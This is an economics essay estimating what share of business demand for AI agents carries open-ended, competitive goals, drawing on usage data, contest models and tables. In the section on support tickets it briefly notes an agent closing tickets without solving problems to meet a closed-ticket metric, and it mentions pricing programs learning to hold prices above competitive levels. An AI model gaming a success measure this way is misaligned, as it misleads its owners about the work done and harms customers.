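OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI models, publish data on how customers use their products. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, nearly 75 per cent of the messages that its business customers sent to agents were for coding or for running computer systems and other agents. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted weekly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, six months after each firm adopted it. At the average firm, 11 per cent of users were engineers and other technical staff, 5 per cent worked in finance and accounting, 5 per cent in marketing and communications, and 4 per cent in sales. The data did not include the size of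 each department, so these figures do not show what share of each department used ChatGPT. Most of the recorded use was chat rather than work by agents.

Anthropic (2026) classified a sample of conversations from one week in February and found that 35 per cent of those on its chat service involved computing or mathematics.

Software therefore leads by amount of use, while sales and marketing lead by number of firms using AI at all. A firm counts once in the Census figures whether one person drafts emails or 500 engineers run agents all day. Counting tokens gives software even more weight. Anthropic (2026), in a later report covering the spring, found that a work conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the typical one, while a conversation that produces an explanation uses about a fifth as many. Building one app therefore counts as much as producing about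 15 explanations, regardless of their value to the people who asked for them.

None of these sources breaks down spending by function. Venture capital firms publish estimates that do, but they own stakes in companies that sell the tools, so their figures need checking before they count as evidence. Token use is the closest substitute for spending data, because AI companies charge heavy users largely by the token.

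Agents are now spreading fastest outside software. OpenAI reports that between February and the summer, weekly business users of Codex, its main agent, grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. It gives no starting numbers, and small groups multiply more easily than large ones. If 10 lawyers became 1,080 while 1,000 engineers became 5,000, engineering would still have added almost four times as many users. The Next Web reports that about 20 per cent of Codex's five million weekly users aren't developers.

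### The table of functions

The first column of figures combines McKinsey's survey, which counts organisations scaling up agents, with OpenAI's records. McKinsey groups some functions together, and "users" means users of ChatGPT Enterprise at the average firm. The instructions are invented, but those for support, sales, marketing and trading follow tasks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. The last column is based on the evidence about advertising, lawsuits, trading and research, and on judgement for the other functions.

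| Function | Share of use | Typical instruction | Does the task have a natural end? | How far the gain comes at a rival's expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 10% of organisations; nearly 75% of OpenAI's agent messages, including system operations | Add a faster checkout and run the tests | Yes, when the tests pass | From none to three-quarters, depending on the classification |
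| Customer support | 5–9% (service operations) | Correct this customer's double payment | Yes, when the customer's problem is solved | Very little |
| Sales | 5–9% (with marketing); 4% of users | Find likely buyers and write to them | No | Mostly, if the buyers would otherwise choose a rival |
| Marketing | 5–9% (with sales); 5% of users | Each week, say where the next advertising dollar would earn most | No | 25–70% for advertising |
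| Legal | 5–9% (with risk and compliance) | Draft a reply to the other side's motion | Yes, at judgment or settlement | Nearly all in a lawsuit, none in drafting a will |
| Finance and trading | 5–9% (strategy and corporate finance); 5% of users | Reconcile last month's accounts; watch the market and propose trades | Yes for accounts, no for trading | None for accounts, nearly all for short-term trading |
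| Cyber security | No separate figure | Find and fix the flaws in this program | Each fix ends, but the defence doesn't | None from competitors; attackers lose |
| Recruiting | 5–9% (human resources) | Find engineers who might join us and write to them | Yes, when the post is filled | Partly, since another employer loses the recruit, who may suit the new job better |
| Research | 5–9% (product development) | Test which of these battery designs lasts longest | Each test ends, but the search need not | Half to three-quarters, though other firms learn from it |

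Some work, such as the search for better medicines, has no natural end but doesn't make anyone else worse off. Sales, marketing and trading are the functions where the work has no natural end and much of the gain is taken from rivals.

Those functions are not yet a large share of agents' recorded work, but some are growing quickly. Anthropic found that in the three months to February, two kinds of work at least doubled their share of the traffic from programs that call its models directly. These were sales outreach, such as researching prospects and drafting emails to strangers, and automated trading, which includes monitoring markets and proposing investments.

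### A closed ticket and one more prospect

If a company receives 5,000 requests for help a month, and each costs $4 for an employee to handle and 10 cents for an agent, using agents for all of them saves $19,500 a month. The company can save this money without taking it from a rival. Cheaper answers also don't create much more work. The number of requests depends on how often customers run into trouble, so the agent has nothing left to do once it has answered them all.

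How well a support task's endpoint works depends on how the company tests whether the agent has reached it. If the company pays for closed tickets, an agent may close some without solving the problem, and the customer will write again. An owner can also give a support agent an open-ended goal, such as keeping customers happier than a competitor's customers. But neither problem is inherent in support work.

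Suppose the same company earns $500 per sale. It has 1,000 excellent prospects, each with a 1 per cent chance of buying, 10,000 fair ones with a 0.1 per cent chance, and 100,000 poor ones with a 0.01 per cent chance. A message is worth $5 in the first group, 50 cents in the second and 5 cents in the third.

| Cost of each message | Prospects worth contacting | Expected sales | Profit after the cost of messages |
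|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (an employee) | 1,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 10 cents (an agent) | 11,000 | 20 | $8,900 |
| 1 cent (a cheaper agent) | 111,000 | 30 | $13,890 |

The company stops sending messages when another one would cost more than it brings in. As agents get cheaper, that point moves from 1,000 messages to 111,000, while sales only triple. The company can also message the same list again next month. Employees' time used to limit how much a firm could write, and agents loosen that limit. Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of discussion with a person in a chat, but only one prompt in a session with its coding agent.

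If ten competing firms all use the 10-cent agent, the 11,000 prospects receive 110,000 messages. At ten seconds to read and delete each message, the prospects spend about 300 hours, compared with 28 hours when employees wrote only to the best prospects. If each buyer chooses one supplier and a firm's chance of being chosen depends on its share of the messages, all ten firms could halve their messages and sell as much as before.

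Real outreach is not quite so wasteful, because some prospects learn about a product they need. As with advertising, whether outreach is informative or combative depends on the product. A buyer may first hear of a new kind of software through a sales message, but learns almost nothing from the tenth offer of the same office printers.

In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents reported cost savings from AI most often in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, and revenue gains most often in marketing and sales. Cost savings usually mean that the firm uses fewer resources, but extra revenue may mean either that customers bought something new or only that they switched from another seller.

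### A finished change in a competitive product

Coding looks more like support. A company asks for a change, the agent writes the code and runs the tests, and the work is complete when they pass. OpenAI thinks agents caught on in software first partly because code gives them clear context and tests make the results easy to check. Much other office work lacks clear criteria for success.

But the change may be part of a contest. The two mattress firms from earlier share 1,000 customers equally and make $100 on every sale. One pays $2,000 to have an agent build a faster checkout, and 50 customers a year switch to it. The firm gains $5,000 a year, all of it from its rival. The rival then builds the same checkout, the customers divide equally again, and each firm is $2,000 worse off than if neither had built it.

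Customers still have a faster checkout. If it saves each of them time worth $3 a year, they gain $3,000 in the first year from work that cost $4,000, and by the end of the second year their total gain exceeds the cost. From the first firm's point of view, the code is entirely a bid for a rival's customers. If we count customers' gains, 25 per cent of the work is positional after one year and none of it is after two.

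The agent only had to build a checkout that worked, which is a bounded task. The managers had the open-ended goal, and they will order another improvement when the rival's checkout gets faster. An agent would acquire that goal only if they delegated it, for example by telling it to keep their checkout faster than the rival's.

People are giving agents larger software tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an AI model to estimate how long requests to Codex would take an experienced person. In a small sample of individual customers, the share who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. The estimates are rough, but the increase is too large for modest errors to explain. Larger requests tend to have less clear end points. A translation is finished when it covers the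 whole text, but someone has to decide when an app is good enough. Anthropic found that users leave far more decisions to its Claude models when asking for an app, website or game than when asking for a calculation or translation.

### Why software is the hardest to classify

Companies use software for nearly every purpose. The same agent can fix a payroll program and improve an advertising system, and both tasks would appear as coding in OpenAI's records. The records don't show what the company hoped to gain from each.

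Some of the work classified as software work serves other business functions. According to OpenAI, recruiters devoted 32 per cent of their agent messages to running systems and agents, and sales staff 26 per cent. A sales manager who sets up an agent to contact prospects appears in these figures as operating a computer system, though the purpose is to win customers.

Much of the remaining work keeps existing programs running. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex users ask it to understand old code, check changes and manage applications as well as to write new code. A firm with no competitors would still benefit from repairing its payroll program. The same is usually true of building software instead of buying it, which 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had done at least once with the help of coding agents. The software company loses a sale, but the new version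 still saves resources if it costs less to make.

We can reasonably classify this work either by what each task produces or by where the buyer's gain comes from. A working program is useful, so none of the software work counts as positional under the first method. Under the second, half to three-quarters of it would count, because software development resembles the research that Bloom, Lucking and their colleagues studied, in which that share of a firm's gain came from its rivals.

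The table applies both figures to OpenAI's agent messages, counting software as 75 per cent of them. OpenAI doesn't divide the remaining 25 per cent by purpose. That work probably ranges from answering customers, which takes almost nothing from rivals, to finding sales prospects, which takes a lot. For this share, the table uses the advertising range, 25 to 70 per cent, as a rough stand-in.

| How to classify software work | Positional software work, % of all messages | Positional work of other kinds, % of all messages | Total |
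|---|---|---|---|
| By what the task produces | 0 | 6–18 | 6–18% |
| By where the buyer's gain comes from | 38–56 | 6–18 | 44–74% |

The choice of classification adds 38 to 56 percentage points to the positional share, while all the uncertainty about the other functions adds 12. A compromise is to count gains taken from rivals only for software that helps a firm compete for customers, leaving out payroll, maintenance and other internal work. Nobody has published a breakdown, but assuming that software for competing is half of the total, the positional share would be 25 to 46 per cent.

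The first classification is closer to the equal-reduction test. If every firm's coding agents did a tenth less work, market shares might stay the same, but customers would get fewer improvements and more faults. The low total is therefore the better estimate of waste, although it misses software that only helps a firm beat its rivals, such as a program that trades a millionth of a second sooner.

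The second classification is a better guide to how much work a buyer will keep ordering. A firm that improves its checkout to win a rival's customers will order more work when the rival responds, even though each order is for a finite task, while a firm that wants its payroll to run correctly will stop ordering once it does.

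## What fraction of demand for AI agents would carry goals with no ceiling?

A firm that wants to stay ahead of a rival has an open-ended goal, but it may give its agents only finite tasks, such as building a faster checkout. Whether an agent with limited ambition would suit the firm depends on the goal the agent receives. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much agent work comes with an open-ended goal, though several studies measure something close to it.

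Anthropic rates how many decisions each conversation leaves to its Claude models, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose only from 3.38 to 3.41 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. An agent can make many decisions on the way to a fixed end point, as it does when it designs a small game, so this rating doesn't show whether a task has one. Johnston and colleagues sorted requests to Codex by the outcome the user wanted, but did not record whether the work had an end. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of an agent called OpenClaw, puts stopping conditions in the same category as goals, approval rules and success criteria, so the category doesn't show how many tasks had a stopping condition. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 tools that agents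 can call, reports that there are few breakdowns of agent use by how general the work is.

### An estimate from three shares

An estimate is still possible from three shares. Call C the share of agents' work that serves competition with rivals, D the share of that work in which the agent receives an open-ended goal, and E the same share for all other work. The open-ended fraction is then

C × D + (1 − C) × E.

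The classification of OpenAI's agent messages puts C between 6 per cent, if all software work counts as useful in itself, and 74 per cent, if software work counts as competitive to the extent that the buyer's gain comes from rivals. The middle case uses 35 per cent, which assumes that half of software work serves competition.

The best evidence for D is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of people working on 86 others. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a structure that people had laid out in advance. For example, one agent that seeks insurers' approval for medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a sealed test environment. The low case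 therefore sets D at 5 per cent (one team in 20) and the middle case at 20 per cent (the four teams without a fixed structure). The high case of 50 per cent is a guess that allows for the larger tasks people have given agents since the study ended in November 2025.

These are imperfect stand-ins, because an agent can follow fixed steps with no end point, or unpredictable steps with a clear one. An agent that searches for new sales prospects every morning may repeat the same three steps forever, while one that investigates a server crash is finished when it finds the cause.

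E covers goals that have no ceiling but take nothing from anyone, such as finding better medicines or cutting a factory's energy use. There is no direct evidence on E, so the table assumes that non-competitive work comes with open-ended goals a fifth as often as competitive work does, because tasks like running payroll, processing invoices and solving customers' problems have natural ends.

| | Low | Middle | High |
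|---|---|---|---|
| C: agent work that serves competition | 6% | 35% | 74% |
| D: share of competitive work with an open-ended goal | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| E: share of other work with an open-ended goal | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Open-ended and competitive (C × D) | 0.3% | 7% | 37% |
| Open-ended and not competitive | 0.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Total | 1% | 10% | 40% |

In the middle case, a limited-ambition agent would suit about nine tasks in ten. The high case holds only if both shares are at the top of their ranges, and no survey supports its figure for D.

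How firms delegate affects the total more than how much they compete. With C at 35 per cent, moving D from 5 to 50 per cent raises the total from 2 to 24 per cent. With D at 20 per cent, moving C across its whole range raises the total only from 5 to 16 per cent.

The table counts messages, and open-ended tasks probably make up a larger fraction of spending. If 10 per cent of tasks are open-ended and each uses five times as much computing as a bounded task, they account for 36 per cent of computing. The factor of five is invented, but there are signs that open-ended tasks do use more. Anthropic found that the kinds of output for which users leave most to Claude's judgement also use the most tokens. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on a day in June 2026, while the heaviest 1 per cent recently averaged about 71 hours or more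 a day by running several at once.

### Why contests may take a growing share

The estimate describes how firms use agents now, but Turner's argument implies that the competitive share will grow. When machines raise productivity in farming, warehousing or hotel cleaning, employment falls because output per worker grows faster than demand. A lawsuit, by contrast, has no fixed amount of work. If one side's software finds more precedents, the other side has a reason to look for more too, which is why Turner saw no limit to the processing power lawyers might use. He thought top lawyers might keep their jobs and incomes even if software took over the searching that junior staff do.

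Suppose a society works 100 hours, 80 on useful goods and 20 on contests. Technology then doubles what everyone can do in an hour. If people want the same goods as before, useful work falls to 40 hours. The contests still take 20, because each side does twice as much in the same time. The contests' share of all work rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and a second doubling raises it to 50 per cent. The same reasoning applies to computing, since a company needs only a limited number of correct invoices.

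The result depends on people wanting little more of the useful goods as they get cheaper. If cheaper software led people to want twice as much of it, useful work would stay at 80 hours and the contests' share would stay at 20 per cent. Turner also accepts that people could use the gains to work less, which would shrink total work but still raise the contests' share of it.

Glode and Ordoñez (2022), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people have enough goods. In their model, each firm divides its resources between creating value and taking value from a rival. A simplified version with invented numbers has two firms with 100 staff each. A worker who makes things produces p. A firm that puts a fraction x of its staff on taking captures k√x of its rival's output, where k measures how effective taking is. Each firm moves staff until both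 uses bring in the same amount, and when the two firms behave alike, this means

p(1 − k√x) = p(1 − x) × k/(2√x).

The left side is what more staff would add by making things, after the rival has taken its share. The right side is what they would add by taking from the rival. The p cancels, so higher productivity in making things does not change how firms divide their staff. If every worker makes twice as much, making things earns the firm twice as much, but there is also twice as much to take from the rival.

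If k is 0.6 and p is 1, each firm puts 11 of its 100 staff on taking, captures a fifth of its rival's output and produces 89. If technology doubles p and leaves k unchanged, output doubles to 178. If it also raises k by a third, to 0.8, each firm puts 25 staff on taking and produces only 150. In that case firms move staff from making to taking even though technology has improved making by far more than taking.

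The model's result holds only if the improvement reaches the whole industry. When only one firm gets better at making things, it puts more staff on making. AI models that anyone can buy come close to the industry-wide case. Technology must also help at least somewhat with taking, and Glode and Ordoñez give legal work, lobbying, high-speed trading and the copying of rivals' inventions as examples. But the model is theoretical, and they do not measure how much technology has improved firms' ability to make or take. They point out that American growth slowed from 3.45 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.64 per cent in the 2010s despite rapid progress in computing, but the slowdown has many other possible causes.

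### What happens when effort gets cheaper

The raffle contest shows how an owner fares if its agent has a limit and its rival's agent does not. The prize is still 100, but each unit of effort now costs c instead of 1. If each rival responds to the other, both choose 25/c units and still spend 25 each. Halving the cost from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles each side's effort from 25 to 50 units.

If one agent stays at 25 units, its rival's best reply is √(2,500/c) − 25, which is about 46 units when c is one half. The limited agent's chance of winning then falls from 50 per cent to 25/(25 + 46), or about 35 per cent.

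| Cost of a unit of effort | Units each side chooses if both respond | Money each then spends | Chance of winning for an agent that stays at 25 units | Its owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 35% | 22.9 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 16% | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 | 5% | 4.8 |

An owner whose agent keeps up always expects to gain 25. When the cost of effort halves, an owner whose agent doesn't increase its effort expects to gain only about 2 less, because it wins less often but spends 12.5 less on effort. The loss becomes severe only when effort gets far cheaper, which is what firms expect of AI.

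Capping an agent's spending instead of its amount of work keeps the limit from going out of date as costs fall. If the price of a unit of work halves from 1 to 0.5, an owner who set the cap at 25 in money can buy 50 units instead of 25, and loses nothing.

By reducing the effort that work takes, AI may also change the kind of work rivals do. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contests in which AI makes routine work, but not creative work, more productive. In the model, weaker contestants do more routine work than they would without rivals, to raise their scores. In nearly 1,500 entries to machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, stronger contestants used about 50 per cent more creative techniques than weaker ones and about the same number of routine ones. These competitions predate ChatGPT, so the results support the distinction between routine and creative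 work but do not test how AI affects it.

If the number of prizes is fixed, a gain shared by all competitors can leave them all worse off. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models research assistants who compete for a limited number of PhD places. If AI raises the number of strong applications for 100 places from 200 to 400, a strong application's chance of success falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The assistants have done more work for the same places, though their professors may get more research from it.

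This kind of escalation can happen without AI. Wang cites figures showing that yearly submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of articles they published fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15 to 6 per cent, and the average paper nearly tripled in length. Some of the extra pages contain useful checks, so not all of that effort was wasted.

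### Choosing how eager an agent should be

An employer can't choose what an employee wants, but the owner of an AI agent has much more freedom to choose what the agent wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a "preference selection game" in which people first decide what their agents will want, and the agents then bargain. It builds on economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a person can gain by sending a negotiator whose incentives differ from their own, usually one less desperate for a deal.

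Suppose a sale would create a gain of 100 for a buyer and a seller to divide. If the seller's agent refuses anything below 60 and the buyer's agent accepts any gain, the seller gets at least 60. If both agents refuse anything below 60, there is no sale and neither side gains. Hadfield and Koh call this danger a "race to the bottom". They raise it as a possibility for economists to study and do not estimate how likely it is.

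The raffle contest can be extended in the same way. Each owner tells its agent how much to value the prize, which may differ from its true value of 100. The agents then compete, and effort still costs 1.

| Value given to first agent | Value given to second agent | First spends | Second spends | First owner's expected gain | Second owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
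| 200 | 100 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| 200 | 67 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the second owner is honest with its agent and the first exaggerates, the first owner's agent wins more often, but the owner's expected gain falls from 25 to 22. The second owner's falls further, to 11, so an owner who cares more about staying ahead than about money would still exaggerate. If both exaggerate, together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

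Exaggerating does raise the first owner's profit if that owner can commit to it openly. The second owner's best response is then to give its agent a value of only 67, because fighting an over-eager opponent is expensive, and the first owner's gain rises to 37.5. Competition for profit can therefore reward the first owner to commit to an over-eager agent, though it doesn't always reward such agents.

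AI agents could also make restraint easier, because they may be able to keep agreements to spend less that human rivals would break. Hadfield and Koh cite Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each can check that the other will cooperate before doing so itself. Pricing programs in experiments have also learned, without any agreement, to keep prices above the competitive level, which spares the firms a price war but makes their customers pay more.

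### Why competitive firms may still want limited agents

Even if competition takes up a growing share of agents' work, the agents need not have open-ended goals. In the raffle contest, an owner who takes cost into account never spends more than 25, however cheap effort becomes.

The cost of running an agent limits what it does, but it doesn't give the goal a ceiling. An agent told to earn as much as possible from a lawsuit, after costs, stops when another brief would cost more than it adds, even though no amount of profit counts as enough. But if the owner leaves the price of computing out of the instructions, or pays a flat fee for unlimited use, the agent has no reason to stop. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI places no limit on how much AI its staff may use, which may be one reason its heaviest users run agents for so many hours. Few other firms can afford an unlimited allowance.

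Instructions that sound boundless often contain limits. Hadfield and Koh quote an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who imagined telling an agent to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction includes a target, a deadline and a budget. An owner whose agent succeeded would probably ask for $2 million next, but the owner would have to make that decision, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal would continue unless somebody stopped it.

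Some apparent limits on an agent's goal are only minimums. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that a team set a measurable threshold before it builds an agent, and gives the example of a hospital agent that must cut delays in discharging patients by at least 20 per cent. The hospital can use this threshold to judge whether the agent was worth having, but whether the agent should stop at 20 per cent is a separate instruction. The hospital would presumably want it to keep looking for improvements.

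A firm with an open-ended goal can also divide it into finite tasks and decide for itself what comes next. Codex users seem to work this way. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take an experienced person over an hour. People tend to ask for large pieces of work first and smaller corrections later, so a person still judges when the result is good enough.

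The drawback is that the person's time limits how much the agents can do. About two-thirds of Codex users in outside organisations never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues studied, while 29 per cent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. Having someone approve each task does little harm in software, where a finished change is useful even if a rival makes a similar one. It does more harm in sales outreach or trading, where the advantage comes from volume or speed, so firms are most likely to give agents open-ended goals there.

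Finally, buyers may prefer a predictable agent to one that achieves more. Pan and colleagues found that teams gave up some capability to keep control. In their survey, 68 per cent of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent of respondents who described how they evaluate agents used human checks. Most organisations had built agents to raise productivity or save staff time, and an agent that does a defined job reliably can do both.

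Some of this caution reflects how unreliable agents were in 2025. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed, though they think human oversight may last as a deliberate design choice. If agents become reliable enough for firms to drop the limits, and half of competitive work has open-ended goals, the middle estimate rises from 10 to 24 per cent. If buyers keep the limits because they want to know in advance what an agent will do, the estimate stays near 10 per cent, even though firms in some industries never stop competing.
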